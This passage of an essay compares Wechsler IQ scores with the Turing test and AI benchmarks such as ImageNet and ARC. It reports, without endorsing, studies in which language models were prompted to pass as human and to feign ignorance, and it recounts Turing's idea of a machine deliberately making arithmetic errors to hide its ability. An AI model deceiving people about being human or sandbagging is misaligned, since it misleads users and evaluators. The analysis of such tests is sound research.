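| Full Scale IQ, WAIS-5 | 0.96 | 3.0 | ±6 |

Similarities is one of the less reliable subtests. Figure Weights has a reliability of about 0.94 in the same report, almost as high as that of the Full Scale IQ. Reliability alone is therefore not a decisive argument for a battery, since a single well-made task can be almost as reliable. But a very precise score on Figure Weights would not measure a person's vocabulary.

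The margin of error can affect whether a prisoner is executed. In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the US Supreme Court banned the execution of people with intellectual disabilities, and states generally require an IQ of about 70 or below as part of the proof of disability. Taub and Benson explain that a prisoner who scores 72 on the WAIS-III has a 95% interval from 67 to 77, which extends below the limit. When they wrote, many state courts ignored this margin. In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), the Supreme Court ruled that states may not treat 70 as a rigid limit without regard to measurement error.

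The margin also doesn't include every source of error. IQ scores rise by about three points for each decade that a test's norms age, a trend known as the Flynn effect. Taub and Benson calculate that a prisoner who scored 72 on the WAIS-III in 2007 might have scored 69 in 1998, soon after the test came out. Adding up subtests tends to cancel chance errors but not this one, because outdated norms tend to push all the scores in the same direction.

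### Whether an uneven profile makes the IQ meaningless

The composite formula uses only the sum of the subtest scores. A person who is one standard deviation above the mean on all ten subtests gets an IQ of 121, and so does a person who is two standard deviations above the mean on five subtests and average on the rest. Psychologists disagree about whether the second person's IQ is meaningful.

In *Essentials of WAIS-IV Assessment* (2009), Lichtenberger and Kaufman advised clinicians not to interpret the Full Scale IQ if the highest and lowest index scores differ by 23 points (about one and a half standard deviations) or more. The argument is that an average of such different scores describes none of a person's abilities well. By that rule, the IQ of 111 in Pearson's sample report should not be interpreted, because the woman scored 124 for verbal comprehension and 97 for working memory.

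Zhu and colleagues list this view among common myths about the scales. They maintain that a Full Scale IQ is invalid only if the examiner has too few valid subtests to calculate it. On the WAIS-IV, 73.5% of people have at least one index score that differs from the average of their own index scores by more than chance error would easily explain. If any such difference invalidated the IQ, most people would not have a valid one. The 23-point rule excludes fewer people, but it still needs evidence that the IQ becomes invalid beyond 23 points.

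Research on prediction has mostly supported using the total score. In 2007 Watkins, Glutting and Lei found that the Full Scale IQ predicted achievement well both in children whose index scores differed significantly from one another and in children whose scores did not. A clinician can therefore use the IQ of someone with uneven scores to estimate how they will do at school. The IQ is less useful for deciding what help they need, because two people with the same IQ may struggle with quite different tasks.

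Clinicians who want a total less affected by memory and speed can calculate the General Ability Index (GAI). In the WAIS-IV, it combines the six core verbal and perceptual subtests. In the WAIS-5, it combines five of the seven Full Scale IQ subtests, leaving out Digit Sequencing and Coding. A companion score, the Cognitive Proficiency Index, combines the main working memory and processing speed subtests.

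Some diagnostic groups show a clear gap between the General Ability Index (GAI) and the Cognitive Proficiency Index (CPI). Zhu and colleagues report that 40 people with Asperger's disorder, which clinicians now include in autism, averaged 102.5 on the GAI and 90.9 on the CPI. Their average age was 23. Their Full Scale IQ averaged 97.5, which doesn't show either their near-normal reasoning or their slower processing. But 34 people with a reading disorder averaged almost the same on both indexes, 89.2 and 90.3, so the gap doesn't identify learning difficulties in general.

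The slides also describe Jane, a retired English teacher of 63 who had trouble remembering things and had started to miss appointments. Her Full Scale IQ was an unremarkable 104, but her GAI was 111 and her Cognitive Proficiency Index was only 93. Her scores on a separate memory scale were also lower than expected from her general ability. The psychologist concluded that she had probably declined from a higher level and recommended a fuller examination of her memory, for which her Full Scale IQ alone would have given little reason.

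Zhu and colleagues warn against routinely replacing the Full Scale IQ with the GAI, because they regard working memory and processing speed as integral to intelligence. They describe the GAI as an estimate of what a person's overall ability would be if these two matched their other abilities. This estimate can be useful, but it is hypothetical, since a person who has to remember instructions at work still relies on working memory. The choice of score can also matter less than it appears. The woman in the sample report has a GAI of 115, four points above her Full Scale IQ, but a difference has to reach about nine points to be statistically significant.

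### Whether the profile itself is reliable

Other critics trust the total score but doubt that clinicians can learn much from differences between subtest scores. In 1990 McDermott, Fantuzzo and Glutting argued in *Just Say No to Subtest Analysis* that psychologists should stop interpreting patterns of high and low subtest scores, because these patterns are unstable and add little to prediction.

The difference between two subtest scores contains the errors of both, while much of what the subtests reliably measure in common cancels out. In the illustrative battery, each subtest has a reliability of 0.80 and any two correlate at 0.45, so the reliability of the difference between them is (0.80 − 0.45) / (1 − 0.45), or about 0.64. More than a third of the variation in such differences is therefore due to chance, compared with 4% for the composite, which adds the scores instead of subtracting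 them.

In 2004, Watkins and Canivez compared the results of schoolchildren who had taken a Wechsler scale twice, nearly three years apart. Strengths and weaknesses from the first test recurred on the second about as often as chance would predict. Some of the children may really have changed in that time, but a profile that does not last is a poor basis for planning their education.

Canivez and Watkins also analysed the structure of the WAIS-IV in 2010, using its norm sample, and found that the general factor accounted for far more of the variation in scores than the four narrower factors did. This supports relying mainly on the Full Scale IQ rather than on index or subtest scores. An index score may be very reliable mostly because it measures general ability, which the Full Scale IQ already measures better.

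The sample report shows how easily chance can change a profile. It classes working memory as a weakness because the woman's index score of 97 is 10.4 points below her average, just over the threshold of 10.37. One more scaled point on Digit Sequencing would have raised the index to about 100 and removed the label. That subtest's standard error is 1.12 scaled points, so she could easily have gained or lost a point by chance.

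Clinicians reply that they don't treat a profile as a diagnosis. Western Kentucky University (2020) teaches trainees to read the overall scores first, then the indexes, then the subtests, and to form hypotheses from them. A low score on a memory task might suggest anxiety or depression as well as poor memory, so the clinician looks for other evidence. Jane's low scores, for example, agreed with her husband's account and with a separate memory test. The reply is convincing when clinicians check their hypotheses, but less so when a busy clinician writes the first one into a report.

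If the two subtests in an index disagree, a clinician can also give more subtests from the same area and calculate an expanded index, as Pearson recommends. In the sample report, this raises the working memory score from 97 to 101, which removes most of the apparent weakness, and lowers the standard error from 4.5 points to about 3.4. Here the critics were right to distrust the first score, but giving more subtests corrected it.

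Schneider, Flanagan and colleagues (2024) defend using profiles to identify learning disabilities. They argue that measurement error makes these methods look less accurate than they are, and that a buffer zone around the cut-off removes much of the apparent inaccuracy. A child who meets the cut-off once and narrowly misses it on retesting has hardly changed, but under a strict rule the two results count as contradictory. This is a better response to the criticism of borderline cases than to the finding that profiles rarely last for three years.

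Some of the statistical evidence about broad abilities goes against the critics. *Four- and five-factor models of the WAIS-IV in a clinical sample* (2018) compared several models of why the subtests correlate. A model with separate but correlated abilities fitted the patients' scores better than one that combined a general factor with unrelated narrower ones. A good fit shows that a model can reproduce the correlations, but not that an individual's profile is accurate enough to act on.

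The value of a profile may also depend on a person's overall ability. *Interpreting the g Loadings of Intelligence Test Composite Scores* analysed a different battery, the DAS-II, in children and adolescents aged 5 to 17. Scores for verbal ability, visual spatial ability, working memory and processing speed depended less on the general factor among those with higher general ability. Their total score may therefore predict each separate ability less well, which gives an examiner more reason to look at the profile. But the profile still contains all the measurement error that McDermott and his colleagues objected to, so an examiner who relies on it needs enough subtests to measure each ability well.

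## The Turing test: what it samples and what passing it shows

A Wechsler examiner who doubts a score can give more subtests of the same ability, but Turing's game has no subtests or norms. The interrogator can ask about any subject, then makes a single judgement about which of the two witnesses is the person. Whether the game can replace a battery of subtests depends on how many abilities a conversation can draw on and how many of them interrogators try to examine.

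### The game and its variants

Turing's game begins with a man and a woman answering typed questions from an interrogator in another room, who has to work out which of them is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then puts a machine in the man's place and asks whether the interrogator will go wrong as often as before. Later in the paper a man takes the woman's part, so the contest is between a machine and a person. Most researchers now regard this version as standard.

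A three-party Turing test has an interrogator and two witnesses. In a two-party test, the interrogator talks to one witness and decides whether it is a person or a machine. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) quotes a 1952 BBC discussion in which Turing imagined something similar, with a jury questioning many candidates, some of them people. Without the people, he said, jurors could answer "machine" every time without proper thought.

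The two-party and three-party forms of the test can give different results. Communications of the ACM's *Beyond Turing* describes a public two-party test that researchers at the University of California San Diego ran in 2023. Interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human in 41% of its games, but they judged real people to be human in only 63% of theirs. Cameron Jones, who ran the experiment, explained that players expected the models to be good and so suspected people of being machines. In a three-party game, interrogators know that exactly one of the two witnesses is a machine and can compare them directly. Jones and Bergen report that in earlier three-party studies, interrogators identified older language models more than 90% of the time.

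Turing set no pass mark. He predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes, which means the machine would win at least 30% of the time. Jones and Bergen used a stricter standard, under which a machine passes if its win rate is not significantly below 50%, the rate expected from guessing. Over enough games, a machine with a win rate of 36% would fulfil Turing's prediction but fail their test. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, concludes that there is no single Turing test, only various tests like it. He would rather ask whether a system consistently passes many of them with many judges.

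### Why one conversation might be enough

Turing compared his game to a viva voce, an oral exam that teachers use to find out whether a student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In his example, the examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line of a sonnet. The candidate says that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the candidate objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner replies that Christmas is a winter's day and that Mr Pickwick, the Dickens character, would hardly mind the comparison. The candidate answers that "a winter's day" means a typical one, not a special one like Christmas.

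These few lines require an ear for metre, a sense of what flatters people, some knowledge of Dickens and the ability to tell typical cases from exceptional ones. A test battery would examine these separately, if at all. The candidate also has to combine them at the right moment. Wechsler thought this essential to intelligence, and it is hard to observe in a subtest that isolates one kind of task.

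The examiner in this example also chooses each question based on the last answer. A high score on a fixed benchmark may mean only that the model's training data included similar questions. In a Turing test, an interrogator who suspects a memorised answer can ask a follow-up question, and Jones and Bergen count this flexibility among the test's main advantages.

The philosopher James Moor made a similar point in 1976, in reply to critics who complained that the Turing test is only one test. According to Kaas (2023), in *Transcendence*, Moor thought this count misleading because an interrogator can use the test to examine many kinds of activity, directly or indirectly. Kaas is less convinced. He accepts a pass as evidence of conversational intelligence, but wants other evidence before concluding that a machine can think like a human.

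A text conversation can test some of Wechsler's abilities better than others. An interrogator can ask for definitions, similarities, general knowledge and mental arithmetic, but can't hand over coloured blocks, and describing a pattern in words makes the task partly verbal. Processing speed is even harder to assess. In Jones and Bergen's experiment, the software delayed each of the models' messages to imitate a person reading, thinking and typing, so interrogators couldn't tell from the timing how fast the model worked.

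An interrogator has time to ask only a few of the questions that can be put in text. Shieber uses a partly red dartboard to show how a few answers can support a conclusion about all the questions the interrogator might have asked. If someone throws 100 darts at random and 75 land on red, it is very unlikely that less than half of the board is red. The board represents all possible questions, and the red area represents those a machine would answer sensibly. If the machine would answer fewer than half of all questions sensibly, the probability that it will do so for more than three-quarters of *k* randomly chosen ones is less than e^(−*k*/16). This bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 questions and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000.

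This is a good answer to the objection that a sample of conversation can never reveal a general capacity. But it assumes that the questions are a random sample of the whole range. Interrogators who ask about only one part of that range learn only about that part. The designers of a test battery deal with this problem by fixing the coverage in advance, so everyone who takes the WAIS-5 gets a block puzzle, regardless of the examiner's interests.

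### Block's lookup machine

The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that a machine that answered every question sensibly might still have no intelligence at all. He uses "intelligent" to mean capable of thought or reason, rather than cleverer than somebody else. Wechsler never had to ask whether his patients were intelligent in this sense.

Block asks us to imagine everything that two people could type to each other in an hour. English has a finite number of words and people type at a limited speed, so the number of possible conversations is enormous but finite. A very large team of programmers goes through them and keeps those in which one side's contributions are sensible, perhaps by deciding what an imaginary Aunt Bertha would say, and the machine stores the results. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that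 begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the interrogator replies, it finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on. Block says such a machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", even though it would converse sensibly for an hour.

Block argues that a machine built by people can still have an intelligence of its own if its programmers gave it general ways of learning and solving problems, just as children have an intelligence of their own though their parents made them. The lookup machine is different because a programmer thought of its every pun beforehand. Block compares it to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The play looks brilliant until we learn how the player does it. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. *Behaviorism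 and psychologism*, a reply to Block, disputes this and argues that the machine's deficiency is in its linguistic behaviour.

Shieber concedes that Block is right in principle but objects to his example on physical grounds. The machine has to store every possible conversation, and the number of these grows exponentially with their length. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) calculates how long a conversation such a machine could sustain. He assumes speech runs at 200 words a minute and each word carries about 5 bits of information, where one bit distinguishes between two possibilities. That makes about 17 bits a second, so each extra second multiplies the number of possible conversations by roughly 100,000.

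Shieber then supposes that the memory fills the entire universe and holds one bit in every Planck volume, a tiny unit from physics. This memory would run out after about 37 seconds of conversation. A universe ten times as wide would add only 0.6 seconds. Signals also take time to travel through the memory, which lowers the limit to about 27 seconds, or 90 words. With a more reasonable storage density of a terabit per cubic centimetre, a machine with a radius of one mile would last less than 6 seconds, or about 19 words.

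Text messages carry less information per second than speech, so a typed conversation could go on for longer before it reached these limits. But even a brief exchange usually runs past 19 words, so engineers couldn't realistically build a machine that gets through one by looking up stored conversations. Block's example is therefore a poor reason to dismiss an actual pass. This doesn't show that every machine that passes is intelligent, and Shieber doesn't claim that it does. A system could still rely on subtler shortcuts than storing whole conversations, and an interrogator might not notice.

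### French's seagulls and made-up words

The psychologist Robert French agrees with Turing that any machine that passed the test would be intelligent, but he thinks the test is too demanding because it requires a machine to think like a human. *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (French, 1990) illustrates this with a story about an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers fail to define flight and decide to certify a machine as flying only if they can't tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. This tests for flying like a seagull, so aeroplanes and helicopters fail, as would bats and hummingbirds. French adds that Turing's test doesn't allow for degrees of intelligence, although most people would say that a dog is more intelligent than a sparrow.

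French also described questions that he expected to expose any machine that had not lived a human life. The interrogator asks a group of people to rate made-up names from 0 to 10. "Flugblogs" would be a terrible name for a breakfast cereal, because it brings to mind "ugly" and "blob". "Flugly" suits a child's teddy bear, because it also suggests "cuddly". The group might also rate dry leaves as hiding places or pens as weapons. The interrogator then asks both witnesses the same questions and picks as the human the one whose ratings are closer to the group's average. French called these questions subcognitive, because the answers depend on unconscious associations. He didn't think a rule against them would help, because ordinary questions draw on the same associations.

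In *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, Turney (2001) replied that a program without a body could answer subcognitive questions using statistics about text. His program searched about 350 million web pages and counted how often words appeared together. *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions* objects that the program failed even on simple examples because it ignored context and how concepts are related.

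That criticism of a word-counting program doesn't necessarily apply to modern language models, which take account of context. Most interrogators took GPT-4.5 for a person, though it has never experienced the world as we have. So French was wrong to think that such experience is necessary to pass, at least if five minutes with an ordinary interrogator counts as a Turing test. His rating questions might still expose such a model, since Jones and Bergen's interrogators had no poll results to compare the answers with. The comparison with seagulls concerns what a pass means, so it doesn't depend on whether machines can pass, and the experiments tend to support it.

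### Imitation as a goal for AI research

If the test rewards resemblance to people, researchers who try to pass it may work on the wrong things. Hayes and Ford (1995), in *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, argued that passing is not a sensible goal for AI and that pursuing it was harming the field. Shieber (2004) summarises several of their reasons. A failure doesn't show researchers what to fix. Success would produce an artificial human intelligence, when the world already has plenty of human ones and can easily make more. The standard also moves as judges gain experience. For example, people now recognise simple chatbots that would have convinced them 25 years earlier. French (2012), in *Moving Beyond the Turing Test*, likewise recommended building computers that interact with people instead of imitating them.

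A Wechsler examiner would find the complaint about diagnosis the most familiar. The psychologist who assessed Jane, the retired teacher, used her index scores to work out where to look. A lost Turing game produces no such scores, though the interrogator may explain what aroused suspicion. The related complaint that nobody can almost pass is weaker, because researchers who run many games obtain a win rate, which comes in degrees. Whether a higher win rate means more intelligence is a separate question.

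Kaas sees the test as an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being good when people make it their target. If he judged the tidiness of his bedroom by the clothes on the floor, he could get a perfect result by gluing them to the ceiling. Turing foresaw a similar problem. He expected interrogators to try to identify the machine by its accuracy at arithmetic, and answered that a well-programmed machine would make deliberate mistakes. In his sample exchange, the witness takes about 30 seconds to add 34957 and 70764 and gives 105621, which is 100 too low. A machine that is excellent at sums would have to hide its ability to pass the Turing test, but doing the same on Wechsler's Arithmetic subtest would lower its score.

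### How GPT-4.5 passed

For their three-party experiment, Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person played eight rounds, some as interrogator and some as the human witness. They analysed 1,023 games. A typical game lasted just over four minutes and contained eight messages.

If a machine wins 50% of its games, it may be indistinguishable from a person, or the interrogators may not be trying. Jones and Bergen therefore included ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s. As Block explains, ELIZA imitates a psychiatrist by searching for key words. If a user mentions their father, it may ask what else comes to mind when they think of him. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately, and Block took such stories as a warning that judges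 may be too easy to fool. If the interrogators had been unable to tell ELIZA from a person, their verdicts on newer systems would have meant little. They chose ELIZA as the human in 23% of its games, significantly less often than chance, so as a group they were paying some attention.

| System | Win rate with undergraduates | Win rate with Prolific participants | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
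| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Every prompt told the language model to convince the interrogator that it was human and gave it background information such as recent news. The persona prompt also told the model to play the introverted young person, keep most replies under five words, leave out apostrophes and full stops, and not pretend to know much about the world.

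With this prompt GPT-4.5 won 185 of 254 games (73%), and without it 50 of 141 (36%). The 95% margins of error are about 5 and 8 percentage points, so chance cannot explain the difference. The model had the same knowledge and capacity to reason in both conditions, but a page of instructions doubled its win rate. This suggests that the test was measuring acting.

Jones and Bergen consider whether the credit belongs to the model or to the people who wrote the prompt, and call this "a distinction without a difference". Developers could train a model to behave this way permanently, and language models may be so convincing because they adapt so easily to instructions. This answer is reasonable if the question is whether a machine can pass, but less satisfactory if the question is how intelligent the machine is, because the prompt improved the score partly by making the model seem to know less.

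The figure of 73% describes GPT-4.5 together with one particular prompt. Jones and Bergen chose their prompt and models after a preliminary study of five prompts and seven language models, and more searching might have produced a still higher win rate. One could still defend 73% as the true measure of what GPT-4.5 can do and attribute the lower figure to poor instructions, since psychologists also make sure that a test-taker has understood the task. But a Wechsler examiner gives everyone the same instructions, whereas a comparison between two models may partly reflect how hard someone worked on the prompt for each.

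The order of the systems is also hard to reconcile with any ordinary idea of intelligence. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, a set of simple rules that Block says fits into 200 lines of BASIC code. In the public test of 2023, ELIZA scored 27%, almost twice GPT-3.5's 14%. Some of Jones and Bergen's interrogators took ELIZA for a human because it was sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect from an AI. GPT-4o might have overtaken ELIZA with a persona prompt, but that would also confirm how much the ranking depends on manner.

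### What the interrogators asked about

Jones and Bergen classified what interrogators did in each game, and a game could fall into several categories. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games, for instance about the witness's day or job, and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half. They asked directly whether the witness was human in 19%, and tested whether it knew about its situation, such as the local weather, in 13%. They asked about knowledge and reasoning, as Turing did in most of his examples, in only 12%.

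The darts in Shieber's analogy clustered in the area of casual social conversation rather than landing at random, so a high win rate supports a conclusion about that area. GPT-4.5 could pass as a person while solving only a tenth of the older ARC Prize puzzles because hardly anything in these conversations required that kind of reasoning. The interrogators could have asked for it, but perhaps they saw no point, since computers are well known to be good at calculation and chess. Jones and Bergen suggest that people now regard social intelligence as the hardest part of being human for a machine to imitate.

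Small talk was also a poor way to identify the machine. Interrogators did best when they said something strange to see how the witness would react, or tried a known trick for making a language model disregard its instructions. When they explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned style (27%), such as a typing error, or how the conversation flowed (23%). Not knowing something was one of the more accurate reasons for judging a witness to be the person, whereas a gap in knowledge can only lower the score in Wechsler's Information subtest.

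A machine that chats with a stranger for five minutes and seems more human than a real person has still shown some skill in dealing with people, or a good imitation of it. Wechsler counted this skill as part of intelligence, though his subtests cover little of it. The machine also had to compete against a live opponent, which no Wechsler subtest requires.

Other interrogators might test a wider range of abilities. Rapaport, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, distinguishes friendly conversation with an ordinary person from aggressive probing by an expert. Jones and Bergen's interrogators knew that one witness was a machine, but most of their questions were fairly friendly. Jones and Bergen suggest that longer games might be a harder test, and that experts, or people rewarded for being right, might do better as interrogators. In their study, however, participants who knew more about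 language models or used chatbots more often had no consistent advantage.

### Whether clues are absent or judges miss them

An interrogator may fail to identify the machine because there are no clues, in which case even a perfect judge would have to guess, or because the interrogator missed them. In the second case, the result may reflect the judge more than the machine. The win rate alone isn't enough to tell which happened.

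*Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) used written answers to questions about short stories instead of conversation. People and GPT models read stories about situations such as lies, irony and misunderstandings, and explained what a character was thinking or doing. The researchers then showed 3,824 other people one pair of answers each, one by a person and one by a model. Half the pairs involved GPT-4 and half GPT-5. Some participants had to pick out the machine's answer and others the person's.

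To find out whether the text contained clues, Zhao and colleagues trained a simple statistical classifier on features such as length, punctuation, repetition and typing errors. It distinguished GPT-4's answers from human ones with 98.3% accuracy. GPT-5's answers were harder to identify but still contained enough clues for 92.5% accuracy.

The researchers measured the judges' performance with d′ ("d prime"), which shows how well someone can tell two things apart, regardless of any habit of favoring the first or second answer. They calculated how often a judge chose the first answer when it was correct and how often when it was wrong. They converted both proportions to distances from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations, and subtracted the second from the first. Guessing gives a d′ of 0. A judge who is right 69% of the time, whichever position the correct answer is in, has a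 d′ of 1, and one who is right 84% of the time has a d′ of 2. A negative value means the judge is wrong more often than right.

| Judge | Source of the machine's answers | d′ when looking for the machine | d′ when looking for the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | GPT-4 | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| People | GPT-5 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.79 | −1.11 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 2.09 | 2.01 |

Human judges did only slightly better than chance against GPT-5. Their d′ values correspond to about 65% correct when they looked for the machine and 55% when they looked for the person. GPT-5's own values as a judge correspond to about 85%. These conversions are rough because the d′ for each pair of answers comes from only a few judgements. The gap between people and GPT-5 is still large, so the same text could pass with one kind of judge and fail with another.

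People did badly partly because they relied on an outdated clue. GPT-4 wrote longer answers than people did, and participants still treated length as a sign of a machine when it no longer distinguished GPT-5. GPT-5's answers differed mainly in their denser punctuation and fewer typing errors. Participants who often used chatbots made better use of these clues when they were looking for the machine. Hayes and Ford had worried that judges change over time, but here many judges had not adjusted to changes in the machines.

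The classifier learned from examples labelled with the right answers, while each person judged a single pair without practice, so we can't fairly attribute the whole gap between them to carelessness. A classifier might also do less well with chat messages. Zhao and colleagues did not tell the models to imitate people. Jones and Bergen did, and their persona prompt also forbade apostrophes and full stops, which removed some of the punctuation that gave GPT-5 away.

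The clues also had very little to do with understanding, since the judges who identified GPT-5 did so largely from its punctuation and spelling. Zhao and colleagues used only answers that had earned full marks, so that nobody could identify the machine by its mistakes. All 120 of GPT-5's answers earned full marks, while many of the human ones did not, so GPT-5 did better than the people it was compared with on the ability that the stories were designed to test.

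## Other single tests: picture recognition, pattern puzzles and text prediction

The result of a Turing test can depend on things unrelated to intelligence, such as whether the judge notices a typing error. AI researchers usually avoid this problem by setting tasks with known answers, which a computer can mark. They still have to choose the task, and at different times they have put great weight on recognising pictures, completing patterns and predicting text.

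### Naming what is in a picture

ImageNet is a collection of millions of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li and other computer scientists introduced in 2009. Research teams competed every year from 2010 to 2017 on a part of it with 1,000 categories, including more than a hundred breeds of dog. Each team trained a program on about 1.2 million photographs and then had it name the main object in photographs it had not seen. The program could make five guesses per photograph, and it made an error if all five were wrong.

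A single test worked very well here because an error rate is easy to understand, a computer can calculate it quickly, and the task changed so little that people could compare programs from year to year. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet had an error rate of 15.3%, while the next best team's was 26.2%. Much of the field switched to neural networks because the gap was so large and researchers trusted the test. By 2015 the best error rate was under 4%. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2015), Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues put the error rate of one well-practised person at about 5%.

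The programs could only name things. A person who can tell a hundred breeds of dog apart can also say who is holding the lead and whether the dog is about to jump, so the programs' results didn't show that they saw better than people. The programs also sometimes relied on different features than people do when naming things. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos and colleagues (2019) used pictures such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People mostly went by the shape and answered "cat", while the networks tended to answer "elephant". Texture had been a good enough guide in ordinary photographs, so networks could rely on it and still get full credit in the competition.

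In *Visual Turing test for computer vision systems*, Geman, Geman and colleagues (2015) tried to test more of what people get from a picture. Their software generates a series of yes-or-no questions about a street scene. The first might be whether there is a person in a marked area, and the next ones whether that person is carrying something and whether they are talking to somebody else in the scene. A human operator supplies the correct answers and throws out ambiguous questions. The system being tested receives the correct answer after each attempt, so later questions can build on earlier ones. Despite the test's name, the system doesn't have to pass for human.

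The software also chooses only questions for which "yes" and "no" are about equally likely, given the earlier answers. Otherwise, a system could do well just by knowing what photographs usually contain. In the same year, Antol and colleagues published *VQA*, a much larger set of questions about pictures, written by people. Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, found that "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is", so a system could often be right without looking at the picture. They rebuilt the set so that most questions came with two similar pictures that required different answers. General-purpose models now handle pictures and text together, and few researchers would treat picture recognition alone as a sign of general intelligence.

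### Raven's matrices

Pattern puzzles have a stronger case as a single test of intelligence as a whole. The British psychologist John Raven published his Progressive Matrices in 1938. Each problem shows a pattern with a missing piece, which the person chooses from six or eight options. Wechsler's Matrix Reasoning subtest works the same way. The problems require no reading and few instructions, so one examiner can test a whole room of people at once. People who do well on them also tend to do well on other mental tests, including verbal ones, and Spearman considered them one of the best measures of g.

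When the test-taker is a program, a good score may not be evidence of other abilities. Carpenter, Just and Shell (1990), in *What One Intelligence Test Measures*, studied how college students solve the advanced version of the test and found that a handful of rules account for most of the problems. For example, the number of lines may increase by one across each row, or each row may contain the same three shapes in a different order. They wrote two programs that look for such rules. One did about as well as the typical student they studied, and the other about as well as the best students. A psychologist could reasonably expect a student with the better program's score to have a good vocabulary too, but the program had no vocabulary, and the researchers had to describe the figures to it in code.

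Multiple choice creates another weakness. Designers often make the wrong options by changing one feature of the right one, so the right option has the most in common with the others. Hu and colleagues (2021) showed in *Stratified Rule-Aware Network for Abstract Visual Reasoning* that neural networks could exploit this. On a large set of computer-generated matrices, the networks did far better than chance when they saw only the answer options.

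### Chollet's case for testing how efficiently a system learns

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that his colleagues were measuring skill and calling it intelligence. Developers can "buy" as much skill as they like at chess or video games by giving a system more built-in knowledge or more training data. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In much simplified form, his measure for one task is:

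efficiency = generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is how much the situations the system must handle differ from those it has practised. Priors are the relevant knowledge the system starts with, and experience is the relevant information it picks up while learning. If two beginners reach the same standard at an unfamiliar board game, one after ten games and the other after a hundred, the first has learned more efficiently. Chollet averages this efficiency over a range of tasks. His full formula relies on a measure of information that nobody can compute exactly, so he needed a practical test to approximate it.

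Chollet's test was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. GPT-4.5 solved about a tenth of the grid puzzles in ARC's first version, now called ARC-AGI-1. Chollet designed 1,000 puzzles by hand, according to *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Each has two to five examples and one test grid, according to *ARCLE* (2024). In the invented puzzle below, which is much smaller than most real ones, R is a red square, B is a blue square and a dot is an empty square.

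```
Example 1            Example 2            Test

R . .     . . .      . B .     . . .      R . B     ? ? ?
. . .  →  . . .      . . .  →  . B .      . . .  →  ? ? ?
. . .     R . .      . R .     . R .      . . R     ? ? ?
```

The first example could mean that coloured squares move down two rows, that the whole grid turns upside down, or that the squares fall until something stops them. In the second example, the blue square moves down one row and stops above the red one. Turning the grid over would have put the red square at the top, and moving down two rows would have put the blue square where the red one already is, so only falling explains both examples. In the test grid, the red square on the left therefore falls to the bottom, and the blue one on the right stops above the red one. The solver has to fill in the whole grid, so there are no answer options to exploit, and gets no credit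 if a single square is wrong.

A solver needs little more than the few examples and the idea that objects can move and block each other. In theory, then, everyone relies on about the same small amount of prior knowledge and experience, so differences in score should mostly reflect how efficiently they learn. This is the best argument for relying on one kind of test. If intelligence is the capacity to learn new things, designers can test it directly with a well-chosen set of new tasks, without listing abilities or deciding how to weight them.

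However, Chollet's own definition of intelligence averages over many kinds of task, and ARC has only one format, which limits the argument. He presented ARC as a measure of human-like fluid intelligence, and fluid reasoning is one of the five abilities that the WAIS-5 reports. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, describes efficient learning as a manifestation of intelligence but questions whether it is all that people ordinarily mean by the word. A retired judge, for example, may be slow to learn new software and still give excellent advice.

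### What the rise in ARC scores shows

ARC Prize released a harder set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, in 2025. Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025) that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 3% on it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra later scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

The newer model is plainly much better at finding rules in small grids, but it is harder to say how much of that improvement extends to other problems. Developers could have achieved it by making models better at reasoning in general, by training them on large numbers of similar puzzles, or both. Chollet designed ARC so that large amounts of training data would not be enough for a high score. But *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced the third version, warns that even carefully constructed sets of fixed puzzles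 can become open to overfitting as training data expands to target them. Overfitting means that a system learns the peculiarities of a test instead of the ability the test is meant to measure.

One way to check is to ask for the same skill in a slightly different form. Someone who understands the falling squares can apply the rule to a larger grid or spot a mistake in another person's answer. If a solver can produce only the one required grid, it has learned less than its score suggests. *PotARCin* (2026) takes a similar approach with ARC-AGI-1, testing whether models have acquired each rule as a skill they can reuse in closely related tasks.

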